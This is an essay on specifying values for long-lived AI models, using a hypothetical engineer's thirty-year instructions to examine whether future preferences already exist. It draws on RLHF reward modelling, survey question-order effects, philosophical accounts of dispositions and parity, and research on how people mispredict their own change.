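# Preferences not yet formed: whether there is a fact about what a person will value, and what follows for specifying values

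## What the problem is

Value specification means defining what an AI system should count as good for the people it serves. A designer can do this with written rules, a model that learns from people's answers and choices, or a procedure such as asking the person again every year. Changes in people's values hardly matter for a system that answers a single question, but they matter a good deal for an assistant that acts on someone's behalf for decades. Over that time, people's tastes, beliefs and moral views shift, and people are poor at predicting how.

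Suppose Ruth, a 30-year-old structural engineer, gives an AI assistant instructions that she wants it to follow until she is 60. It is to turn down any job that would take her off building sites and into management. If she is gravely ill and cannot speak for herself, it is to refuse treatment that would leave her permanently dependent on others. It is also to send a tenth of her income to a named charity that hands out mosquito nets, and to ignore other requests for donations. The assistant can do all of this because it reads her mail, answers recruiters, holds her medical directive and can move her money.

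The instructions can go wrong in two ways that look similar from outside. The first is that Ruth may be mistaken about herself. Suppose that, because of her knees and her temper, she would be sick of site work by 45 on nearly any course her life could take. Then there was already a fact, when she was 30, about what she would want at 45. She got it wrong, and a shrewd friend or a good statistical model might have done better.

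Or there may be no right answer yet. Suppose that what Ruth comes to want done with her money depends on whether she has children, which colleagues she falls in with, and which appeals the assistant lets through. On one course she is still paying for mosquito nets at 55, with conviction. On another she has put everything into the town where she lives. Nothing true of her at 30 determines which life she will lead. In that case, she has no preference about giving at 55 for her instruction to misreport. More data about her might help the assistant estimate how likely each course is, but the likelihood depends partly on what the assistant itself does. Better information can correct a person's error about herself, but if there are cases like this, where there is no preference yet to learn about, somebody has to decide who or what may settle the question.

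Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a similar but smaller case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. They ask which Alice the assistant should serve. In Ruth's case the interval is thirty years, and on some points the younger Ruth may have had no basis for a preference.

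### What "preference" can mean

Ruth wrote down a stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual worries that people may not report honestly and that the wording of a question can sway the answer. Economists have often looked instead at revealed preferences, which are what a person's choices show. If Ruth keeps taking site jobs over better-paid office ones, she reveals a preference for site work, whatever she says in a survey. Recommender systems, the software that decides what to show people on shopping and video sites, rely largely on this kind of evidence. An informed preference is what a person would want if they reasoned well and had the relevant facts.

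In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists six things an AI system might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, a person's interests, and values in the moral sense. He finds problems with both kinds of preference. Revealed preferences are hard to infer because many different sets of preferences would make the same behaviour optimal. Choices also give evidence only about situations that people actually meet. Ruth has never been gravely ill, so no record of her behaviour bears on her medical directive. To use informed preferences, someone has to decide how to correct the preferences they observe, and the data don't determine which corrections to make. A fully informed person can also still want something harmful.

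Each of these preferences also belongs to a particular time. Ruth's informed preference at 30 is what she would want at 30 if she had better facts. It may differ from what she will want at 55, whether or not she is better informed then. Her instructions also include a preference about her own preferences, which Franklin and colleagues call a meta-preference. She does not want to become someone who would enjoy running a department.

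### Reward functions and the fixed target

To act on any of this a system needs it in a form it can compute with. The usual form is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. If Ruth's reward function gives 8 to a year on site and 3 to a year in management, a system that maximises reward will turn the managers down. Over a long run, the standard aim is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

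$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the system does, and $H$ is the number of steps, which for Ruth is 30 if each step is a year. Unlike the situations and actions, $R$ has no time index, so the same rule scores her year at 31 and her year at 59. This is the fixed-target assumption. One could include her state of mind in $s_t$ and let the score depend on it, but as Carroll and colleagues note, this does not answer the normative question of whose evaluation of a given year ought to count.

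Nobody writes out $R$ by hand for something as tangled as a person's wants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a leading method for training chatbots to behave as people would like, learns it from answers. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses that people picked. The trainers then adjust the chatbot until its responses score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the most common link between picks and scores, the Bradley–Terry model. In it, the chance that someone prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their scores $r$:

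$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

A gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Suppose Ruth answers the same question about giving twenty times. At 30 she chooses A all ten times, and at 45 she chooses B all ten times. The formula doesn't include when she gave each answer, so the best fit to all twenty is a gap of zero. The fitted model therefore describes her as indifferent between A and B, though she wasn't indifferent at either age. The fitted gap would be the same if she had tossed a coin each time and chosen each option ten times.

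There are decent reasons for building things this way. Trainers need many comparisons, and they can pool them only if the older answers are still evidence about the same thing as the newer ones. Collection is also quick. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives six weeks as a typical delivery period for a preference data contract, and few people's values change much in six weeks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the assumption but grants that it is reasonable for systems that deal with people over short stretches. Its objection applies to assistants that serve one person for a long time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) adds a related objection, that using RLHF means assuming people can judge a response on the spot. Ruth can judge today whether a reply to a recruiter was polite, but not whether refusing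 the job will prove good for her at 50.

The assumption is also common well beyond chatbots. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) report in *Moral Change or Noise?* that the standard way to build moral views into an AI system is to ask people for them once. Written principles can fix values in place just as a dataset can, because a method may adopt a particular set of values as its static target, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes.

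Some newer work does allow for preferences that change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an explicit memory of a user's preferences and revises it from feedback as they drift. This is hard to do well. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six-month conversation histories for simulated users whose preferences change after a life event, such as becoming a chief executive. The user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference. The researchers then asked 25 models which of five replies would suit the user now. The best model was right 52.8% of the time. When wrong, all 25 chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only difficult questions, so the bias towards the old preference is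 the more informative result. In a smaller test on 200 questions, adding one sentence that stated the change raised the scores of two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, by 22 and 11 points.

In that benchmark, though, the generator assigns each simulated user one definite new preference after each change, so there is always a right answer. Tracking drifting preferences similarly presupposes that there is a true state to estimate at every moment. It would help the assistant notice that Ruth no longer likes site work. But if her later views on giving depend on which appeals she sees, tracking would not help the assistant decide which ones to let through when she is 35.

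### Four kinds of change

When Ruth's instructions and her wants come apart, several different things may have changed.

A change of taste is a change in what a person enjoys. She might like being up on a scaffold in bad weather at 30 and like a warm office at 50, even if she has learned nothing new about the work and hasn't changed her view of what matters in life.

A change of belief can change what a person wants done without changing her aim. She might leave instructions to give money to a certain charity because she thinks it prevents many deaths for the money. If she learns that another charity does this for less, she will want the money moved. If her instructions had stated the aim instead of naming the charity, she would not need to change them.

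A basic value is something a person wants for its own sake. Suppose a woman at 30 values independence more than a long life, and her medical directive reflects this. At 58, after some years of nursing her father, she values time with the people she loves more than independence. She knows of no fact that would show she miscalculated at 30.

Her moral code is what she thinks she and other people ought to do, whether or not she would like doing it. At 30 she thinks a stranger abroad has as strong a claim on her as a neighbour, but at 50 she thinks neighbours come first. Unlike her new fondness for offices, this change gives her grounds to call her earlier conduct wrong.

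These are not always easy to tell apart. A fair test for a change of belief is whether the younger Ruth, given the new information, would have rewritten the instruction herself. New information can also precede a change in values. News of her father's illness may set off such a change, but the new ranking doesn't follow from that news combined with the aims she held at 30. Tastes and basic values are harder to separate, because with both she eventually runs out of reasons and says she just has that preference. They differ mostly in how much of her life she arranges around them.

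The sorting matters because the available tools suit some kinds better than others. The concept of informed preferences was designed for changes of belief, where the assistant can ask what Ruth would want if she knew what it knows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when preferences change through drift, a deliberate choice to become different, or a transforming experience, the later preferences are in no sense better informed than the earlier ones. The usual training data do not distinguish between the kinds either. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects to treating all human feedback the same way, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.

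### The questions that follow

One question is how well people predict what they will want in ten or thirty years, and in which direction they err. Another is what authority Ruth's words at 30 keep once she disagrees with them at 50. Accurate prediction would not settle the second question, because Ruth might correctly foresee at 30 that she will someday want the treatment and still forbid it.

The remaining question is what a value specification should do about this. It could hold the assistant to the original text, or have it follow Ruth's preferences as they change. It could have the assistant work out what she would come to want under better conditions, or it could specify which ways of changing her are acceptable without specifying what she should end up valuing. The choice is hardest when she had no preference to record at 30 and the assistant's conduct will help determine which one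 she forms.

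## Preferences that are unknown and preferences that do not yet exist

What is true of Ruth at 30 determines whether her instruction about giving misstates a preference of hers or there is no preference for it to misstate. The difference is easiest to see if we ask the same question about different versions of Ruth: at 55, will she want a tenth of her income to go to mosquito nets abroad or to the town where she lives?

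### Four versions of Ruth

Suppose Ruth already has a preference that nobody, including her, has noticed. She gives to the nets on principle, but only people she can picture have ever really moved her, and she has been quietly paying a neighbour's heating bill. She would end up giving to the town on nearly any course her life could take. Her preference exists but is unknown, so learning more about Ruth as she is now would bring someone closer to the right answer.

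A different Ruth has never considered the matter and makes up her mind when somebody asks. Schwarz (1990) writes in *Response Alternatives* that survey researchers typically assume people either recall an opinion from memory or compute one on the spot, and this Ruth does the second. If the caller has just mentioned how many lives the nets save, she says nets, and if he has just mentioned that the library is closing, she says the town. She may stand by her answer for years, but before the call she had no preference for it to report, only some of what she would use to form one.

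Now suppose she has thought hard about giving and chooses nets however the question is worded. Her attitudes still don't determine how she would weigh strangers against her neighbours after raising children among those neighbours for twenty years. Her preference about giving at 55 is unformed, and her present attitudes underdetermine it, meaning they are compatible with either answer. An observer with a complete description of her might be able to predict how she would respond to each course her life could take, but not which course it will take.

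The remaining possibility may persist when she turns 55. She knows everything she thinks relevant about both options, but she doesn't find either one better, and she doesn't find them equal. A small improvement to one option tests whether she finds them equal. If the net charity finds a donor who will add 5% to her gift, that gift is plainly better than it was. Had she thought nets and town exactly equal, the extra money should have tipped her towards nets, but she is as undecided as before. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes options related in this way as "on a par".

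Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, reconstructs Chang's argument with apple pie and lemon sorbet. Someone tastes both and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the pie with cream is still not tastier than the sorbet, so the pie and sorbet were not equally tasty. Chang chose desserts to block the reply that the person is just ignorant. Only tastiness to the eater matters, and the eater has tasted both, so it is hard to say what fact is missing. The reply is more plausible in Ruth's case, since she could well be unsure how much she cares about strangers. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, similarly holds that when neither of two things is better, they may be only imprecisely equally good, and may remain so after one improves.

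A reward function cannot represent this Ruth. Let $N$ be the gift to nets, $N^+$ the same gift with 5% added, and $T$ the gift to the town. If neither $N$ nor $T$ is better, the function must set $R(N) = R(T)$. It must also set $R(N^+) > R(N)$. Then $R(N^+) > R(T)$, but Ruth does not prefer $N^+$ to $T$. On Chang's view, a person in this position can still choose rationally by committing to one option, and her commitment gives her a reason she didn't have before. If so, Ruth's preference for nets could begin when she commits to them, and until then there would be no preference for an assistant to discover.

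### Why behaviour doesn't settle it

All four women could have identical bank records, with a tenth of their income going to nets every month. There is a mathematical reason to doubt that anyone could tell them apart, even from a very long record.

Write $\pi$ for everything Ruth does and would do, in every situation. Write $R$ for her reward function and $p$ for the process that turns a reward function into conduct, including any habits and mistakes. Then

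$$\pi = p(R)$$

and an observer sees only the left-hand side. Suppose Ruth always takes site work over office work. Perhaps she likes site work and picks what she likes. Perhaps her reward function is $-R$, so that she likes offices, and she reliably picks what she likes least. Or perhaps she has no preferences at all and runs on habit. All of these produce the same conduct everywhere, including in situations that nobody has observed, so further observation cannot rule any of them out. A rule that favours simple explanations doesn't help much either, because the perverse Ruth is just the ordinary one with two minus signs added. This is worse than the difficulty Gabriel raised for revealed preferences, because here the observer cannot even assume that the behaviour is optimal.

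Nobody would take the perverse Ruth seriously. Her friends guess what she wants all the time, and she often confirms that they are right. They can do this because they share many assumptions, mostly unnoticed, about what people enjoy and what sort of mistakes they make. Engineers use the same assumptions. Someone who trains a filter to catch headlines that people click but don't want to read has to decide which headlines those are, because click records don't show it. These assumptions work well in familiar circumstances, but there is less reason to trust them about circumstances that no one has yet lived through.

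This result concerns inference and does not show that people have no preferences. A parallel argument would prove that computers have no files, because the charges in a chip are compatible with any set of files if nobody says how the word "file" relates to them. Even a rough account of that relation removes most of the difficulty. The identification problem therefore doesn't rule out any of the four Ruths. To tell them apart, an observer needs assumptions about how Ruth's preferences show up in what she says and does. Asking her the same thing under different conditions also helps.

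### Answers that depend on the previous question

In 1948, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to send news back to their home countries. They also asked whether a Communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters, and they varied which question came first. Stark and colleagues give the result, taken from a 1950 article by Hyman and Sheatsley, in *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020). When the question about Communist reporters came first, 37% said yes to it (some accounts give 36%), compared with 73% when it came second. About 90% supported admitting American reporters when that question came first, and about 66% when it came second.

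If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 36 people in every hundred had an answer about Communist reporters that depended on the order of the two questions. These people are better described as having some attachment to a free press and some to their own side in the Cold War, and never having ranked the two. The first question drew their attention to one of these attachments. They resemble the Ruth who makes up her mind on the telephone. The question about American reporters may have reminded people of fairness, but that doesn't make 73% the true figure. Those who began by refusing Communist reporters had the same reminder when they came to the American ones, and many applied it by refusing those too. More information therefore doesn't favour one order over the other.

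This does not apply to every respondent. Some presumably held firm views about press freedom or national security and would have given the same answers in either order. Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* partly supports this with a reanalysis of Schuman and Presser's data from a later version of the experiment. Almost all the people who would admit Communist reporters also said yes to American ones, whichever question came first (96% and 99%). Among people who would refuse Communist reporters, 40% said American reporters should be admitted when asked about them first, but only 22% did when the question about Communist reporters came first. These groups of opponents were small (40 and 74 people). The order of the questions also changed who counted as an opponent, so the two percentages describe somewhat different kinds of people.

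Smith found a clearer gradient on another topic. Interviewers asked people whether they agreed with six gloomy statements about society, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, either before or after asking how much confidence they had in major companies. Among those who agreed with exactly three statements, 10% expressed great confidence when the statements came first and 33% when they came afterwards. Among those who agreed with all six, the figures were 6% and 12%. Among those who agreed with none, the order had the opposite effect. Smith suspected that the middle group included many people with weak attitudes or none, whom the questions could easily sway. He tried to confirm this but found only slight support.

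People also answer survey questions when they almost certainly have no opinion to recall. Kalton and Schuman's *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* describes an experiment in which interviewers asked about two proposed laws that few people, if any, could have heard of. About 30% gave a view, but 10% or fewer did when the interviewers offered "no opinion" as a choice.

The same review includes a question very close to Ruth's situation, about what people most want in a job. Of those who chose from a printed list of five things, 59% picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, and 17% picked chances for advancement. Of those who answered in their own words, 21% named the first, 2% named the second, and nearly 60% named something not on the list. To test whether a clumsy list might have hidden preferences people already had, the experimenters rebuilt it from the spontaneous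 answers. The two forms of the question still produced different distributions.

If people can be this unsettled about existing issues, they will be more unsettled about issues that don't exist yet. In the Middle Ages, emperors and popes fought for decades over who could install a bishop, a question hardly anyone has a view on today. Nobody at the time had a view on data protection. In 2070 there will be a political dispute whose main terms no one alive today would recognise. People will take sides by fitting it under a moral framework they already hold. More than one framework will usually fit, and their mood, their friends and which faction speaks first will all affect which one they use. The new issue will then reshape that framework, which they will carry into the next dispute. Their position therefore depends on contingent events, and anyone who controls those events can steer it.

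### Vinding's information argument

All of that evidence concerns particular questions. In the 2018 essay *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding argues that the gap is general and that no human mind could avoid it.

He argues that an exact representation of the world would take far more information than a brain can hold, even if it covered only the beings on this planet whose welfare matters. Because people cannot represent the states of all those beings, he infers, they cannot have exact preferences about them. Their preferences are coarse and heavily compressed, and already fail to pick out a unique answer to countless current dilemmas. The problem is worse for the future, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with time.

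Vinding argues that a person's present preferences fix no unique answer to most of what the future will bring, and that talk of preserving or extrapolating their values makes sense only very vaguely. A defender of fixed preferences might object that one can work out what a person would say about a new dilemma once they understood it. Vinding replies that small inputs reverse judgements. A modest number of arguments he hadn't considered led him to give up classical utilitarianism, which weighs happiness against suffering, for negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. He infers that even someone with near-perfect knowledge of a person's brain would have to guess at their later verdict.

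In his most concrete example, he asks how confidently anyone could tell from your brain today what you will want for dinner in twenty years, when the dishes contain ingredients that nobody has invented yet. The preference will probably depend on things that happen to you in between. He makes the same point about our ancestors of ten million years ago, whose preferences had no bearing on space colonisation.

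The step from storage to preferences is weaker than it looks, because a short rule can rank an unlimited number of cases. Suppose a state of the world consists of $n$ features, each present or absent. There are $N = 2^n$ such states, and to store an arbitrary ranking of them, one item after another, takes about $\log_2(N!)$ bits. With 20 features that is roughly 19 million bits. With 300 features there are more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no brain could hold the list. But a person doesn't need a list. She can give each feature a weight $w_i$ and score a state $s$ by adding up the weights of the features it has:

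$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, x_i(s)$$

where $x_i(s)$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. Three hundred numbers, which would fit on a page, now rank every one of those states. Storage limits do show that nearly all possible rankings are too big for a head. They don't show that a person's own ranking is one of the big ones.

That answers the storage premise, but it doesn't establish a fact about dinner. The new ingredient is feature 301, and the page has no weight for it. A general rule such as "whatever I enjoy eating at the time" covers it, but only by referring to a preference that hasn't formed yet. Ruth's rule, "Do the most good with my money", has the same problem. It ranks every option only once someone has specified what counts as good and how much, and those judgements might change. Most people probably don't hold any single rule, either. The respondents of 1948 had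 two that conflicted. Vinding did have a single rule, but he dropped it even though it was about as short and general as moral rules get.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about small inputs, which also needs care. A verdict can be hard to predict even if something already settles it. The weather three weeks from now is hard to predict, but it may still follow exactly from the present state of the atmosphere. Vinding needs the deciding inputs to lie outside the person, and in his dinner example they do. Your brain today doesn't contain the restaurants you will walk past, so it cannot by itself determine how they will affect your tastes. This version of the argument succeeds, but for a narrower reason than its talk of information suggests. It establishes that some preferences are unformed. How many are unformed depends on how often later events would make a difference,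 which varies from question to question. Ruth at 30, for example, does not want anyone to torture her at 55, and it is hard to think of an ordinary life that would change her mind.

Vinding thinks safety work still has a point despite all this. He thinks people can build coarse rules and institutions that seem best to them now, but that nobody should expect more precision than that.

### Whether the future already settles the matter

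One objection is that when Ruth turns 55, she will presumably want her money to go somewhere. If she wants it to go to the town, then anyone who said 25 years earlier that she would was right. What they said was therefore true when they said it, so there was already a fact about her later preference.

Philosophers have argued over this pattern of reasoning since Aristotle asked whether it is already true today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Some accept the conclusion and hold that a statement about the future can be true now because of what will happen, even though nothing in the present guarantees it. Others hold that such statements are neither true nor false until the predicted event either happens or fails to happen. A third group counts a statement as true only if it holds in every way things could still go. On this view, "she will prefer nets or she will prefer the town"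 may already be true, although neither half is.

Which camp is right matters little here. Even if the defender is right and it is true now that Ruth will prefer the town at 55, it is true because of the course her life will actually take, which includes her assistant's conduct. Suppose that when she is 35, the assistant must decide whether to let the town's appeals reach her. If it lets them through, she will come to prefer the town, and if it blocks them, she will stay with the nets. Either policy would then serve "the preference she will have". Each course leads to its own future preference, so somebody has to choose a course before the phrase identifies anything the assistant could act on.

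The question for value specification was whether Ruth's attitudes at 30 contain the answer, and they don't, even if determinism is true. The whole state of the universe at that time would then fix her preference at 55, but it would do so by way of her colleagues, her children and the assistant's circuitry. She might also have no preference at 55, because she might find the two options on a par.

### Preferences as dispositions

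A better defence appeals to facts about the present. Sugar in a jar is soluble even before anyone puts it in water, because solubility is a disposition, a readiness to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. On this view, a preference is a disposition to give a certain answer under suitable conditions. If Ruth at 30 would choose the town after understanding the options and thinking calmly, she already prefers it, even if she has never thought about giving in middle age.

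This view explains how people can have preferences about things they have never thought about, and it gives a sensible account of preferences that exist but are unknown. The trouble is deciding what counts as "suitable". In 1948, many Americans were disposed to admit Communist reporters if a question about American reporters came first, and to refuse them if it didn't. Both dispositions were real and present at once. To say that only one of them was the preference, someone has to rule that one question order is the proper test. A red coat looks grey at dusk, but everyone agrees that its colour should be checked in daylight. Pollsters have no such agreed standard for the order of questions.

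A further difficulty is that asking can produce the answer. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever something touches it. The wire is dead, but current would flow if you touched it. The case where Ruth makes up her mind on the telephone is similar. It can be true that she would say nets if you asked, even though she has no preference for nets yet, because the call would create it.

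The order of the steps may also affect where reflection leads, even if a person has a year and all the relevant facts rather than a telephone call. *Valence & Normativity*, an essay in a series on how the brain marks thoughts as attractive or repellent, contrasts moral deliberation with mathematics, where the same axioms lead to the same theorems for everybody. When a person deliberates, coming to like a way of thinking changes the rules for later steps. Someone who decides early to trust gut feelings will treat the next argument differently from someone who has decided to distrust them. According to the essay, the process may end in different places depending on the path, or go round in circles without settling. It derives this from a theory of the brain and reports no experiment that follows people through long reflection, so how often it happens is an open question.

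If it happens to Ruth, then "if she had thought it through, she would have chosen the town" has the same problem as "if I had tossed this coin, it would have landed heads". David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the two best-known theories of such conditionals. Lewis held that "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false, since each outcome occurs in some of the nearest possible situations. Stalnaker held that neither is determinately true, although "it would have landed one way or the other" is. Neither theory gives the defender a true answer of the form needed. The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina held a bolder view, that there are truths about what each free person would do in any fully specified circumstances. But even this view gives one answer for each set of circumstances, and doesn't settle which answer should count as Ruth's.

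Part of the dispositional view is still useful. If a person would give the same answer under every wording, order and course of reflection that anyone could reasonably propose, nobody has to choose among those conditions, and it seems fair to say that the preference exists now. Ruth's aversion to torture easily meets this standard, though her view on giving at 55 may not.

### Learning what one values

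People often talk as though there had always been a fact about what they wanted. "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I never really did" sounds like the correction of a mistake. Participants on LessWrong, a discussion forum devoted to reasoning and AI, have disagreed about whether talking this way commits anyone to the view that the person is learning about something fixed.

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* defends talk of learning about values by comparing them to a computer-generated object on a television. The object doesn't exist anywhere, but a viewer can notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will still be there in a minute. For values, the "screen" is the stream of reward signals in a person's brain, the internal feedback that makes experiences feel good or bad. On this view, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent valuation sums up that stream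 more compactly than any account without one. The essay concedes that the signals might not compress in this way, in which case the sceptic is right.

This gives a way to distinguish learning about one's values from changing them. Someone who believes he wants power, and then finds himself squeamish about mistreating people to get it, may realise that he would have been squeamish at any earlier time. He has then learned more about values that stayed the same. But when people have children or grow old, their bodies may give them different signals for years. Their values have then changed, because two valuations in sequence summarise the record of signals better than one.

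Critics on the forum found this line harder to draw. A man who tries something he expected to love and finds it dull has arguably learned about the thing rather than about his values. Others doubted that the supposed learning converges on anything. Under the essay itself, one commenter raised the case of rats that avoid salt until they lack it and then seek it out. One could say that their values changed, or that they valued a stable body throughout. The reply was to adopt whichever description compresses the signals better. Another commenter described a child who grows up among hard-working, puritanical friends and comes to find duty rewarding, but who would have come to love puzzles with different parents. It is unclear what fact about the child before either upbringing these later feelings could be evidence of.

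The compression test can handle a record that already exists. It could show that Ruth at 30 has been wrong for years about enjoying site work. But the signals of her next 25 years don't exist yet, and they could turn out in either of two quite different ways. In either case, she may be able to look back at 55, find a single consistent valuation in them, and say that she has finally learned what she cares about. She could be right about those 25 years even though she had no preference on the question at 30.

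## How well people foresee changes in their own values

Ruth's instructions depend on a forecast about herself. At 30, she expects to keep wanting site work, valuing independence over a longer life, and caring about mosquito nets until she is 60. Where she hasn't yet formed a preference, she could at best give odds on what it will be. Psychologists have mostly studied the simpler question of whether people expect to change as much as they actually do.

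Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, reported that people expect to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remember changing over the last ten. They called this the end of history illusion because people of every age seemed to think their own development had just about finished. Their evidence covers more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. Nearly all came from the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about four in five were women.

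### Predictors and reporters

In the first study, 7,519 adults filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned them to fill it in again either as they thought they would in ten years ("predictors") or as they would have ten years earlier ("reporters"). For each person, the researchers calculated how much the two sets of ratings differed, in either direction, on five traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness, and averaged the results. They compared predictors with reporters ten years older, such as 30-year-olds with 40-year-olds, so that both groups described the same decade of life. Predictors expected less change than reporters remembered, and the gap was about the same size at every age.

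The second study is closest to Ruth's case. A new group of 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values, such as hedonism, success and security, from an inventory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The gap between predictors and reporters was larger for values than for personality, with standardised coefficients of −0.46 and −0.14. It shrank with age but was still −0.34 among participants aged 50 and up.

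To study changes in taste, the researchers asked 7,130 people about their favourite music, holiday, food and hobby, and about their best friend. One group said whether each had been the same ten years ago, and another said whether each would be the same in ten years. People predicted less change than others reported (coefficient −0.19), though the difference was smaller in the oldest group (−0.08).

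The last experiment measured the error in dollars. Of 170 people recruited online, some named their favourite band and said what they would pay today to see it perform in ten years. Others named the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier and said what they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group offered $129 on average and the second $80. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay for future chances to indulge a present taste. Economists call a closely related tendency projection bias.

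All of these comparisons depend on memory. If people reporting past change exaggerated it, those predicting future change may have been right. The researchers checked this against a separate American panel, the Midlife in the United States survey (MIDUS), in which 3,808 adults took a personality test in 1995–96 and again in 2004–06. They measured agreement between two sets of scores with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical and lower the more they differ. The correlation was 0.52 between the two MIDUS tests. In the researchers' own sample, it was 0.51 between current and recalled personality and 0.65 between current and predicted personality. On these figures, people remembered about as much change as actually occurs in a decade, and expected less.

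### What the critics objected to

Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that Quoidbach and colleagues had not followed anyone over time. The obvious test is to record a person's prediction and check it ten years later. The MIDUS panel is a poor substitute because its participants took a different personality test. Quoidbach and colleagues answered the worry about memory by arguing that people can hardly be wrong about who their best friend was, but Jarrett objected that they cited no data for this. Their supplement also gives some reason for doubt. They dropped a question about favourite films because more than 200 people left it blank and seemed to find it hard to remember.

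Jarrett also thought the concert comparison unfair. People know whether an old favourite band's later albums were any good, and may have seen it live several times since. They don't know these things about a current favourite's next ten years and may hope for the best, so they could name a higher price without believing their own taste will stay the same.

The most damaging objection came from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who called the analysis "a somewhat subtle mistake, but a bad mistake". *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains it with an example. A man scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion. He expects his score to change by about 15 points over ten years but doesn't know in which direction, so he could end up at 35 or 65. If a researcher asks him to predict his score, his best single answer is 50, the average of the two. The researcher then wrongly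 records that the man expects to stay the same.

Write $c$ for a person's current score and $P$ for the uncertain future one. A predictor who gives a best guess supplies $E(P)$, so the researchers compute the left-hand side below. Reporters have already lived through one outcome each, so their average, if they remember correctly, is the right-hand side:

$$|E(P) - c| \;\le\; E|P - c|$$

The right-hand side is larger whenever people are unsure whether their score will rise or fall. Predictors and reporters would therefore differ even if everyone foresaw exactly how much they would change.

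The questions about tastes have the same flaw. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 40% chance that each of her five favourites will be different in ten years. "The same" is the likelier answer for each one, so she predicts no changes, although she expects two on average. Big Think makes a similar point in a postscript to its account of the paper. The researchers originally let people answer on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which allowed them to express some doubt. On that scale the coefficient was −0.06, about a third of the figure they got after reducing the answers to "same" or "different".

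Ellenberg's point applies especially to unformed preferences. If nothing about Ruth at 30 determines whether she will later favour strangers or neighbours, "about where I am now" may be the best single answer she can give, yet in this design it counts as evidence of the illusion.

Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They asked another 1,163 people only how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years, or would change over the next ten. Nobody had to name a direction, and people still expected less change than those ten years older remembered. This is the best evidence in the paper that the illusion is more than an artefact, but it isn't conclusive. People may answer the general question by picturing a particular future self and noticing how familiar it looks, which brings back the original problem. The study also had no earlier scores to check memories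 against, so people who reported a lot of change may have been exaggerating.

*Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* reports that readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the raw data, and that the end of history illusion largely disappeared when they did the comparison properly, though only some of the data sets allowed it. Blog comments are weaker evidence than a published reanalysis, but these fit the mathematics. The post concludes that the effect, if real, is probably much smaller and more fragile than the original paper suggested.

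### Following the same people

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, came closer to testing people's predictions directly. They questioned 155 American college students in December 2013 and again a year later, and 203 students in May 2016, just before graduation, and again that September. Four months is a short time, but leaving college might change somebody.

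Participants first rated their personality and values and predicted the ratings they would give next time. The second time, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their earlier answers. The graduating students also answered ten factual questions each time and estimated their scores, which gave the researchers one measure that didn't depend on self-description.

Across six measures, people predicted less absolute change than their two sets of ratings showed. The average gap was $d = -0.72$, where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a gap of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. People also remembered less change than the ratings showed ($d = -0.51$). They predicted less change than they remembered, as Quoidbach and colleagues had found, but this gap was small ($d = -0.18$).

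Molouki and colleagues then tested whether people's predictions and memories of change were biased toward improvement. They had asked 100 other people how they would feel about a rise or fall in each trait and value. These people welcomed rises and disliked falls in everything except conformity, so the researchers counted rises as improvements. Participants predicted more improvement than occurred ($d = 0.22$), but their memories showed no such bias on average ($d = -0.03$), although recall was too rosy in the first panel and not in the second.

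In the first panel, personality ratings fell for about half the students over the year, by an average of 12.25 points on a 100-point scale. These students had predicted a rise of 3.62. Ratings for the other half rose by 13.07, compared with a predicted rise of 7.73. The students who declined were wrong by about 16 points, and those who improved were wrong by about 5. Molouki and colleagues conclude that people specifically neglect the possibility of getting worse.

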